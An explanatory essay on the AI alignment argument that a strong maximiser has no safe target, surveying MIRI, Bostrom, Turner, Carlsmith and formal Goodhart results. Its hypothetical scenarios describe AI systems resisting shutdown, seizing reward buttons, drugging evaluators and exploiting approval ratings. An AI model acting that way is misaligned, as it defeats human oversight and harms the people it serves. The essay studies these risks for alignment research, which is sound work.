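# The unsolved question of what a powerful maximising AI would maximise

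## The claim and its terms

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers, or people more widely, intend. Much of the theory concerns an idealised system that predicts the results of its possible actions and takes whichever action will make some quantity as large as possible. Some alignment researchers argue that a very capable system of this kind would probably cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows of a quantity it could safely maximise and nobody can control which quantity a trained system would end up maximising.

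Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Some doubt that advanced AI will maximise anything. Others accept that nobody would know what it would maximise, but deny that this is a reason to expect a bad outcome rather than a good one. The argument has several versions and no canonical text, so much depends on what its terms mean.

### How a consequentialist maximiser chooses

A consequentialist maximiser is a system that picks the action it predicts will lead to the outcomes that rank highest on one fixed measure. The name describes how the system chooses and implies nothing about ethics. The measure is the system's target quantity, also called a utility function or an objective in the technical literature.

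Suppose a library with 10,000 books lets a computer system control lending, and the target quantity is the number of books on the shelves on 31 December. The system considers three actions and predicts the result of each.

| Action | Books on the shelves on 31 December (the score) | Loans during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Email reminders to borrowers | 9,400 | 31,000 |
| Send a courier for every overdue book | 9,700 | 28,000 |
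| Stop lending | 10,000 | 0 |

The system stops lending. It has calculated correctly, since 10,000 is the highest score available. The collapse in loans doesn't affect the decision because the score doesn't include loans. If the target had been loans, the system would have used the same procedure and predictions to choose the emailed reminders.

Real predictions are uncertain, so the general rule uses probabilities. Let P(o | a) be the probability that the system assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and let U(o) be the score of that outcome. The expected score of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(o | a) × U(o), and the system takes the action with the highest expected score. No actual program could examine every action, so in practice the system takes the best one it can find with the time and computing power it has. A strong maximiser is one that predicts accurately and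 searches a very wide range of actions.

Because outcomes are uncertain, a system that maximises its expected score may keep taking precautions even when its target sounds modest. If the library's score is instead 1 when every book is on the shelf at the end of the year and 0 otherwise, the system can never earn more than one point. Once it has stopped lending, it may estimate the chance of a full shelf at 99.9%. Locking the doors might raise that to 99.95%, and posting guards might raise it a little further. Each precaution increases the expected score, and the rule doesn't specify a probability that is high enough.

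### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

The library's score depends only on how things stand at the end of the year. An objective can also score the action itself. Suppose the system gets 1 for emailing a reminder when a book is overdue and 0 for anything else it might do at that moment. What happens to the book afterwards doesn't affect the score. Such a system gains nothing by finding clever routes to a result, which makes it much less troublesome. The drawback is that somebody must already have worked out which action is right. Participants on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, have pointed out that a goal defined only in terms of actions would have to contain almost all of the AI's intelligence before it produced anything useful.

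*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post on the same forum, distinguishes preferences over future states from other kinds of preference. A system with preferences over future states chooses between plans by looking at the world after each plan is over, ideally long after. Other kinds of preference can also depend on what happens along the way. The post borrows an example from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and keeps doing this all evening. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza ends up on the table, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen.

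An observer could not tell these two customers apart. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made the point more generally in 2018, showing that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may score entire histories of the universe. So the claim that "a capable AI will maximise a utility function" is consistent with any behaviour until one specifies what the function scores. If the function scores only outcomes, the claim does limit how the AI could behave, and it becomes alarming.

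Some things people care about can't be expressed as a ranking of final states. "People end up in control" can be, but *Consequentialism & corrigibility* notes that a system could satisfy it by disempowering everyone now and handing power back much later. "People remain in control" rules that out because it concerns the whole course of events. The post concludes that consequentialism comes in degrees, and that an agent could combine preferences about the future with other kinds of preferences, as humans do. One commenter rejects this vocabulary, arguing that preferences over histories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world. That dispute is mostly about wording, since scoring only the final state is still different from scoring how events lead to it.

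### Choosing a target and predicting one

The claim that nobody has a safe target for a strong maximiser runs together two problems that can come apart.

The choice problem is the claim that we know of no quantity we could safely hand to a strong maximiser. Alignment researchers illustrate it with an imaginary box. The user types in any mathematical function, and the box returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. Such a box could easily cause a disaster, but it is very hard to name a function that would make it do good in the real world. In a version discussed on LessWrong, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, accepts any goal as a replaceable part, and the question is whether any nontrivial goal could be installed without catastrophe. One participant objected that a superintelligence need not have goals at all and might arrive gradually.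 The questioner replied that the scenario was a toy model, not a forecast. That reply seems fair, because the scenario grants the designer perfect control over the target to isolate the question of what to do with that control.

The prediction problem is the claim that we cannot control or predict which quantity a trained system would end up maximising. Engineers train a modern AI system by writing a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour or results, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to improve the scores. The engineers do not write the system's goals directly, and many different internal targets could produce the same good scores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has studied such problems for about two decades. Its 2025 public statement, *The Problem*, compares training with natural selection. Selection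 favoured only genetic fitness, yet humans came to want sweet and fatty food, which once went along with good nutrition but, since the invention of junk food, often does not.

Solving either problem would leave the other unsolved. If philosophers found a perfectly safe quantity to maximise, developers could reward a system for increasing it and still get a system that maximised something else, which had only risen and fallen with the safe quantity during training. And if developers learned to install any target with complete reliability, even one as pointless as the amount of diamond in the universe, they would still have no safe target to install.

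MIRI calls the problem of picking the right goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting any particular goal into the system inner alignment. Its researchers regard both as unsolved and inner alignment as more fundamental. They think developers cannot yet suffer from a carelessly chosen goal, as people in stories suffer from careless wishes, because developers cannot yet make an AI adopt the goal they choose. If they are right, outer alignment matters less in the near term than its prominence in popular accounts suggests.

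### Origins

The popular accounts descend from an earlier stage of the debate, which centred on the problem of choosing the right goal. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal was to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In his scenario, the disaster begins when a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. Bostrom assumed that the designers would specify the machine's original motivations. He recommended friendliness as the top goal, citing Yudkowsky's work on the idea, and expected a system that started out friendly to stay that way, since giving up a goal is rarely a good means of achieving it. He also favoured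 building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, as protection against other dangers. MIRI's researchers, who now want a worldwide halt, have a different picture of how AI gets its goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, all of which a system could use to count grains of sand. If the thesis is right, a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily see that making paperclips is a foolish aim and drop it. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

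The thesis is about what is possible, though both sides of the debate sometimes treat it as a stronger claim. Bostrom himself noted that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human interests, may still be hard in practice. The thesis also does not imply that an AI is likely to maximise paperclips. It does imply that we cannot count on capability to bring good aims with it.

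Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI spent part of the 2010s looking for a utility function over future states that would leave a system willing to be switched off, but found none that fully worked. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* recommends a 2017 talk at Google by Nate Soares of MIRI as an accessible introduction to that effort.

### The argument in numbered form

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

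1. Sufficiently capable AI will act like a strong maximiser of some quantity defined over outcomes.
2. We can neither choose a safe target quantity for such a system nor control which one it acquires.
3. Most quantities, maximised hard, are disastrous for people.
4. So catastrophe is likely.

MIRI's statement comes close to asserting all of it. MIRI supports premise 1 by arguing that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing goals. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which always plays to win and changes its tactics when an opponent gets in the way. On this view, an AI that could complete a large engineering project would need the same persistence.

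*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, supports premise 1 in another way. Wentworth argues that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve gathering resources and pursuing goals flexibly, without regard for human values. Because this is a claim about plans, it would apply even to a system that only wrote plans for people to read.

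A commenter on the post found the argument's weak point by changing the task. With "win a chess game against a grandmaster" in place of "cure cancer", the argument has the same structure but clearly fails, because chess programs win without any such behaviour. With "take over the galaxy", it looks much better. The argument doesn't show where curing cancer falls between the two. Other readers suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and its entanglement with the real world, which is plausible but doesn't locate the threshold either. Premise 1 therefore needs an account of which tasks require strong maximisation, and its defenders mostly offer intuitions about that.

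Premise 1 also fits some kinds of AI better than others. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the competence of the language models of that time almost entirely to imitation of human text, with a deliberately rough figure of 99%, and calls it implausible that their good behaviour concealed a ruthless plan. It expects future systems to get their abilities from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from reward, and expects premise 1 to describe those systems far better. It also warns that language models would move in that direction as developers trained them more heavily on succeeding at tasks.

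Carlsmith (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without premise 1. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out a six-premise argument that does not rely on utility maximisation. It requires only systems that outperform people at powerful tasks, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what power over humans would let them do. Its alignment premise is that building such systems without unintended power-seeking will be much harder than building ones that do seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, and in 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Refuting premise 1 would therefore defeat the numbered argument but leave much of the worry about advanced AI in place.

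Premise 3 also draws on Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracked something valuable tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it hard. It concerns targets that come close to what people want, like the library's count of books. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. It covers targets with no connection to human wants, since a system that maximised almost anything might compete with people for the resources they live on.

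Much of the argument depends on premise 3, as a common reply to the argument shows. The reply is that if nobody knows what a powerful AI would maximise, nobody has grounds for expecting a harmful target over a harmless one, and so nobody has more reason to expect catastrophe than safety.

This symmetry rebuttal is sound against anyone who argues straight from premise 2 to the conclusion. "We do not know what it will want, so it will probably kill us" is a bad inference, and people who state the argument quickly often say something close to it. The situation changes once premise 3 is added. MIRI compares the rebuttal to saying that you will either win the lottery or lose it, so your odds of winning must be 50%. Someone who does not know which ticket they hold can still know that most tickets lose. Bostrom makes the related point that when many goals call for the same means, we may be able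 to predict some of a system's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals.

The lottery comparison is only as strong as premise 3. We can estimate the odds that a lottery ticket will lose because we know roughly how many tickets lose and the winner is drawn at random. Nobody has a comparable list of target quantities, and training does not draw from one at random. Critics therefore object to counting arguments that infer "a harmful target is likely" from "most targets are harmful". A defender of the conclusion has to show both that most targets are harmful and that training would not reliably select the harmless ones.

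## Naming a quantity whose maximum people could accept

The most direct way to test the choice problem is to propose a quantity and work out what a strong maximiser of it would do. This assumes, as before, that the designer controls the target completely. A quantity passes if people could accept the result, even if they would have preferred a different one.

### Happiness and reward

The first candidate is reported happiness, scored as the average answer people give when a survey asks them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Curing diseases and reducing poverty might raise the average to 8. Drugging everyone, or threatening anyone who answers below 10, would raise it further. Maximising this score goes wrong because it depends only on people's answers, which are easier to change than their lives.

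Scoring happiness itself would remove that flaw, but someone would have to define it, and the system would produce whatever met the definition with the least effort. Yudkowsky thinks almost any error in the definition would be ruinous because, on his fragility-of-value thesis, human value has several components and losing just one could leave the future almost worthless. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples in an essay on AI and control of the future. If boredom were left out, the highest-scoring future might be one superb experience replayed forever. If concern for contact with reality were left out, it might be a population living in simulations, and if consciousness were left out, a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

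The best general argument for the thesis is an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Let U be what people really value and U′ a slightly wrong version of it. U and U′ are correlated among familiar options, but the correlation may break down across the vastly larger set of outcomes that a powerful search covers. If it does, knowing that an outcome has the highest possible U′ gives no information about its U. The best estimate of its U is then the average over all possible arrangements of matter, most of which are worth nothing to anyone.

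Carlsmith points out that this is not conclusive, since somebody still has to show when and why the correlation breaks down. Katja Grace, another researcher, objects that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences each delete a whole component of value, which is not the same as getting every component slightly wrong. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who once worked at MIRI, suspects that human values overlap, so that losing one would do limited damage, much as a trained neural network keeps working after losing some of its neurons. The thesis is therefore more convincing about large omissions than about small errors, and formal results on misspecified objectives help make this difference precise.

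A designer could avoid defining anything by letting people award points. The target would then be the reward signal itself, meaning the number of points that arrive. Theorists study this case with AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and then acts to collect as much reward as possible. If the points come from a button that a person presses, Yudkowsky notes, the agent could do well by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. It would then have a reason to guard the button against anyone who might take it back. (Whether a system trained with rewards would end up maximising reward at all is part of the prediction problem.)

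### Approval and the search for errors

A system could instead maximise human approval of its plans. People can read a plan before anything happens, and would reject one that involved drugging them. The researcher Alex Turner argues that this target fails too, because a system that maximises an evaluator's output is searching for the evaluator's errors.

The plan that a human evaluator rates highest is likely to be overrated, partly for a statistical reason. Each rating can be treated as the plan's true value plus an error. If all the plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average. With 1,000 plans the average is about 3.2 points, and with a million it is about 4.9. Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse. It does little harm to a person choosing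 among three research projects, who might at worst pass over the best one because of a bad mood. A strong maximiser considers far more plans, and human errors need not follow a bell curve, since some plans might contain an argument so persuasive that the evaluator would give them any score at all.

Turner gives the example of a mother and two imaginary versions of her son. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans involving the gym get slightly better ratings. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head would make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy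 has no reason to look for such a trick.

Better evaluators don't obviously help. Turner imagines enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years considering each plan, and argues that some possible plan would still impair all of them and make them return an enormous number. Another proposal is to improve the evaluator along with the system, on the grounds that checking a plan is usually easier than producing one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the system knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to defeat it.

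Turner's argument applies to systems that choose their actions to get a high rating. It does not apply to every system that people train by rating its behaviour, because such a system might come to value the thing they were rating. He regards the problem as a result of designing a system to seek high ratings, not as a basic difficulty of alignment. One reply is that a planner that exploited errors in its own scoring would be fitting its actions to noise, so it would act incoherently, which would limit its power. That might make the system less dangerous, but approval would still be a poor target.

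### A modest task

Even a small chore might be unsafe to maximise, though it covers far less than a sweeping target. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) recounts an example from Soares's 2017 talk. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

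The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, presumably including a dry floor. A penalty for flooding would fix that omission but not the others. If the broom scores only for a full cauldron, it also has the same reason as the library system to keep taking precautions, which might include preventing anyone from switching it off. People would be happy with the full cauldron but not with everything else in the plan. Making the task smaller does not help much while the system still maximises its chance of success. Limits on its effort or side effects might help, but they change how the system chooses its actions.

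### Diamond

Every target so far involves people, whose wishes are complicated. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) leaves people out and sets the problem of describing a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if run on a sufficiently powerful computer. Running the program would be catastrophic, since the Earth contains a great deal of matter that could become diamond. The problem tests whether anyone can specify even a simple target in the outside world.

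*Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. An atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds, which are bonds of shared electrons, with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score of an entire history of the universe, h, is

U(h) = Σ Tᵢ(h),

where Tᵢ(h) is the total time that carbon atom i spends in that state, measured along the atom's own path through space and time. A million atoms that stay bonded in this way for ten years add ten million atom-years to the score.

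Even with unlimited computing power, difficulties remain because the computer is part of the world it is rearranging and may have to deal with other agents that can predict it. A simplified version of the problem places the computer outside the physical world and removes those agents. The main remaining difficulty is then probably ontology identification. An ontology is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains, and ontology identification means connecting a target stated in human terms to whatever the system's own model contains, even as that model changes.

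*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the reference site Arbital, distinguishes two obstacles. People may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a diamond really is. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but have no way to find the diamonds in the system's model.

AIXI faces the second obstacle in its purest form. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs, such as the stream of bits from a webcam. As *ontology identification* explains, the designer knows what the predictions mean but not what the rest of the program represents. One program might contain a model of every atom on Earth in a format that nobody could recognise. The designer can therefore score only the inputs. An agent told to maximise pictures of diamonds would arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it those pictures.

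The obvious repair is to fix the format in advance. Imagine programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclear physics. They require every model to consist of indivisible atoms, label each carbon atom "6", and attach a list of the atoms bonded to it. The score counts every 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s. The design then fails as follows:

1. Experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics.
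2. The system cannot represent such a world directly, because all its models consist of indivisible atoms.
3. The simplest explanation it can express is that it lives in a world of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives.
4. It therefore acts to increase the diamond in that imaginary outer world. Real diamonds count for nothing, because they contain no indivisible carbon atoms.

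It is not clear what the system would do at that point, but there is no reason to expect it to make many diamonds. A sensible system would decide that "carbon" had always meant nuclei with six protons, and carry on. The article calls this step utility rebinding. When the article was written, nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it.

Rebinding also calls for judgement. A system that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but he could include that clause only because he already knew that neutrons existed. The article compares the question to the moral status of chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds, and then learn that minds have parts, must decide how much to care about a creature with some of those parts.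 A powerful system's decision about what counts as a person would matter much more than its decision about carbon-14.

The system could ask its programmers about hard cases, if it could still identify the programmers. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it might be unable to identify any after its model of physics changes.

All of this can happen without a revolution in physics. A realistic system would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and would revise these descriptions whenever it found more efficient ones. The article suggests restricting the system to models in a transparent causal language, in which designers could look up "the causes of pictures of diamonds" or inspect the list of categories. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification"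 covers many problems of varying difficulty, including a large group that arises when a model changes its level of detail. If so, some may be solved before others.

Modern neural networks may help here because they learn their concepts from data. Some researchers expect any good predictor to learn roughly the same concepts as people do, because they think the world has natural divisions. A more cautious view is that the concepts will match well for electrons but poorly for anything that depends on a mind's own workings, such as "easy to understand". If so, networks may help more with defining diamond than with defining human welfare.

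### What the diamond problem is for

Soares thinks the point of the diamond problem is how hard it is to build a mind with anything like a "goal slot", where a designer could insert a target. People often miss this, he thinks, and propose a training method that might make an AI care somewhat about diamonds in some situations. He expects the first artificial minds to have a tangle of mechanisms instead of a goal slot, and their eventual behaviour to depend on how conflicts among those mechanisms happen to resolve. He thinks a full superintelligence would behave as though it had a single goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal. In his view, most of the alignment problem lies in directing a powerful mind at any chosen goal at all.

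On this reading, the diamond problem has as much to do with the prediction problem as with the choice problem. Failing to solve it is evidence that a designer who has chosen a target may be unable to express it in a form a maximiser could use, not that every target is bad.

Taylor reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, by asking what it would take for an AI to adopt a human's values. She identifies ontology and indexicality as the main obstacles. The meaning of an indexical expression, such as "me" or "here", depends on the position of whoever uses it. Suppose Alice wants good food in her stomach. If Bob copied her desire, he would fill his own stomach, so to serve her he has to convert "my stomach" into "Alice's stomach". That conversion is easy, but it gets harder when the value depends on fine details of Alice's mind, as her taste in art does. Taylor compares the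 missing theory of such conversions to relativity, which converts measurements between observers who are moving differently, and she expects the theory to be hard to work out.

The same difficulty applies to any target involving this world and these people, since the system needs a way to pick them out from its own standpoint. The diamond maximiser with the outdated physics chose its actions to benefit the wrong world. Taylor allows that training on human text could bring an AI's concepts closer to ours. She also favours research on enhancing human intelligence, partly because enhanced humans would already have human values and would need less translation.

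### Empowerment and reflection

Another approach is to maximise people's ability to pursue whatever they value, without specifying what that is. One proposal on LessWrong would have an AI maximise human empowerment, which is roughly the range of futures people could bring about through their own choices. Its defender points out that death is the least empowered state, so the AI would keep people alive. He also argues that most of what people want, apart from food, sex and simple pleasures, involves empowerment in some way.

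But he expects the AI to empower itself before it empowers humanity. A score based on how much power people have eventually doesn't protect them in the meantime, and the target "people end up in control" had the same flaw. The maximum itself is also strange, because people who have children or make binding promises give up some of their options, so the AI would have a reason to stop them. And if the score counts all possible futures equally, the power to arrange a desert's sand in a trillion patterns could outweigh the power to cure an illness. The designer could give more weight to the futures that matter, but that would require the description of human values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

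Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the most ambitious candidate, is what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had time to reflect. If a system maximised that, people would have no considered objection to the result, because their considered objections would have helped to determine it. This makes it the most attractive target in theory, but somebody would still have to specify whose wishes count, what reflection involves and how to combine conflicting wishes.

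People's wishes may conflict badly even after reflection. Carlsmith says that agreement on reflection is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. His example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday decisions, but if they could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and it is not obvious that they would stop after more thought.

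Carlsmith uses the same examples to question the fragility thesis. If every small difference in values is ruinous under strong optimisation, then most people are like paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view. He rejects that conclusion and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. If he is right, a target can be somewhat wrong and still be acceptable, and the choice problem is less severe than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. But nobody knows how much error would be acceptable, or in which directions.

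### Whether language models already supply a target

Older discussions often assumed that designers would have to write the target as code. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considers a superintelligent machine tasked with curing cancer and warns that it would act as programmed, even if the program didn't match its makers' intentions well. In a later MIRI version, the machine steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. In a version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

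The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such examples assume a superintelligence with a very primitive grasp of instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he described as "far from the best", to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

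This was one conversation with an older model, and what the model wrote doesn't show what a system with real power would do. Thorstad had specified only speed as the target, but the model's answer included other considerations. The exchange is therefore mild evidence that advanced AI need not maximise a single quantity, but it doesn't identify a quantity that would be safe to maximise.

Barnett makes the stronger case. He distinguishes an AI that understands human values, which might lie or keep quiet about them, from an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. MIRI's writers called such a function a solution to the value identification problem, and Barnett shows that they used to describe the problem as hard. He argues that GPT-4, released in 2023, came close to providing one. It answered ethical questions roughly as sensibly as an ordinary person, so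 developers could ask a more capable successor to rate outcomes and use the ratings as a target. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language so well so early.

Yudkowsky replies that understanding a value is different from pursuing it. He says he always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily, and that the hard part is getting those judgements into its preferences. He compares better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, an improvement to a part that was never the main obstacle. He thinks preferences are harder to get right because failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere.

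That reply does not refute Barnett's main claim, which was that a system able to state human values might supply the specification that designers had lacked. This would be progress on the choice problem even if the prediction problem remained unsolved. Barnett never said that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone could make another system care about them.

A critic in the same debate observed that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would help much with alignment. Barnett's defenders reasonably replied that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model built into an AI could share the AI's knowledge and assess every step of a plan.

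Whether that is enough depends on what the AI does with the assessments. If it consults them during ordinary work, an ordinary person's level of judgement may well be adequate, and Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more. If it maximises them, the language model becomes the evaluator in Turner's argument. The AI would search every outcome it could describe for the one with the highest rating, and the model would have misjudged some of the best-rated descriptions. Barnett is optimistic that people can keep such evaluators reliable with the help of other tools. But the evaluators would have to stay reliable while a much more capable system searched for their mistakes, and sensible answers to ordinary ethical questions are weak evidence that they would.

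## How much a designer would have to specify

Any target a designer writes down will probably be slightly wrong, so it matters how much error a strong maximiser can tolerate. Mathematical models show that a small error can be ruinous, but only under certain assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several features of the world but can name only some of them. The system maximises a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) that covers only the named features. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

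Suppose there are 100 units of a resource to divide between two goods, a and b. People value both, but the proxy includes only a, so a strong maximiser gives all 100 units to a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted feature further to raise one that the proxy includes.

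How bad this is depends on what people lose when b runs out. The table compares two possibilities for the true value of a division: the sum of the square roots of a and b, and the sum of their natural logarithms.

| Units of b left | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.000001 | 10.0 | −9.2 |

With square roots, people lose at most about 29% of the value, but with logarithms, the value falls without limit as b approaches zero. Square roots fit something people could do without, such as ornamental gardens, and logarithms fit something like breathable air. The designer made the same mistake in both cases, so we can't tell how dangerous a proxy is just from knowing that it omits something.

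Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do the damage. Optimising any incomplete proxy that increases with the features it names will then eventually push utility below any given level, whatever method the system uses. The loss in the square-root example is limited because b can't go below zero, and at zero people still have 10.

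A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, summarised the theorem roughly as showing that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. That summary is fair, and it shows how much the result depends on whether such a region exists. The reviews were mostly positive, though the official who summed them up mentioned a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

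The paper's example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero. The feed that maximises this proxy scores about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. This is a substantial loss for users, but far from a catastrophe.

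Optimising a bad proxy can also help for a while. Suppose the logarithmic example starts with 20 units of a and 80 of b, which is worth 7.4. Moving units from b to a raises the value to 7.8 at an equal split. Further moves lower it, and it is back to 7.4 when a has 80 units. A designer watching the system could turn it off at the peak and keep the gain.

With more features, the designer can also change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this produces steady improvement until no choice of features stands out as the best. At each step, the designer names the features that people would most benefit from increasing, given the resources each one uses. The system must waste no resources, change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and leave the designer free to change the proxy, which a strong maximiser would usually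 have a reason to resist. Another remedy is to hold every omitted feature constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But the system would then have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody had listed.

### Errors with heavy tails

Other models treat a proxy as the true value plus a random error, as in the optimiser's curse. Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve but much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses the standard fact that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. An enormous proxy score may therefore come almost entirely from error.

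The paper proves that for some proxies, optimising harder eventually yields no more true value than not optimising at all. For others, the true value keeps growing despite the proxy's error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, since it means all the benefit disappears, not that people end up worse off than when they started.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a worse case, in which over-optimising a measure does infinite harm to the goal. The paper finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when the measure's error follows a bell curve. When the error follows a heavy-tailed power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top candidates. The paper suggests that selecting less than the top 49% of candidates can then be counterproductive, even if the measure's overall correlation with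 the goal is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, the figure is 14%.

Earlier formal work often assumed that the error was independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when neither the true value nor the error is heavy-tailed. They also give an example in which over-optimisation still occurs when only the error is heavy-tailed.

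A high correlation on ordinary cases therefore gives limited reassurance about what a strong maximiser would do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives another example of a small error with large effects. In it, a reward function slightly confuses things people want for their own sake with things they want only as means, and maximising it produces poor results when judged by what people actually want.

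### Two kinds of ignorance

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers ask how much information about people's wishes a target must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. They define an outcome as a complete record of what happens and a policy as a complete rule for how the system behaves. The true reward, r, scores each outcome from −1 to 1 according to how much the designer would like it. The system doesn't know r and instead maximises a proxy reward, r′, which also depends only on the outcome. Since the system knows how the world works, it can find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

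The paper compares this system with two ignorant ones. One is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would probably fall over and lie there. It would be useless, but too incompetent to do much harm. The paper calls the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy the contemporary value, and uses it to represent the designer's situation before any AI is in use.

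An uninformed reward function also contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes, but the system that maximises it knows the world very well. Suppose the robot is now superintelligent and maximises the score that a random neural network gives to camera images. The best-scoring images might look nothing like the present world, and the robot would do everything it could to produce them. The primordial value is the expected true reward from maximising the best uninformed target. In the situations the paper covers, nearly all outcomes are worth about zero to the designer, and the primordial value is also about zero.

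The contemporary value is much higher, and the difference is the primordial-contemporary gap. A safety threshold lies somewhere inside this gap, and the paper counts any expected performance below it as catastrophic. In this model, competence causes the catastrophe, since a system that behaved at random would be safe.

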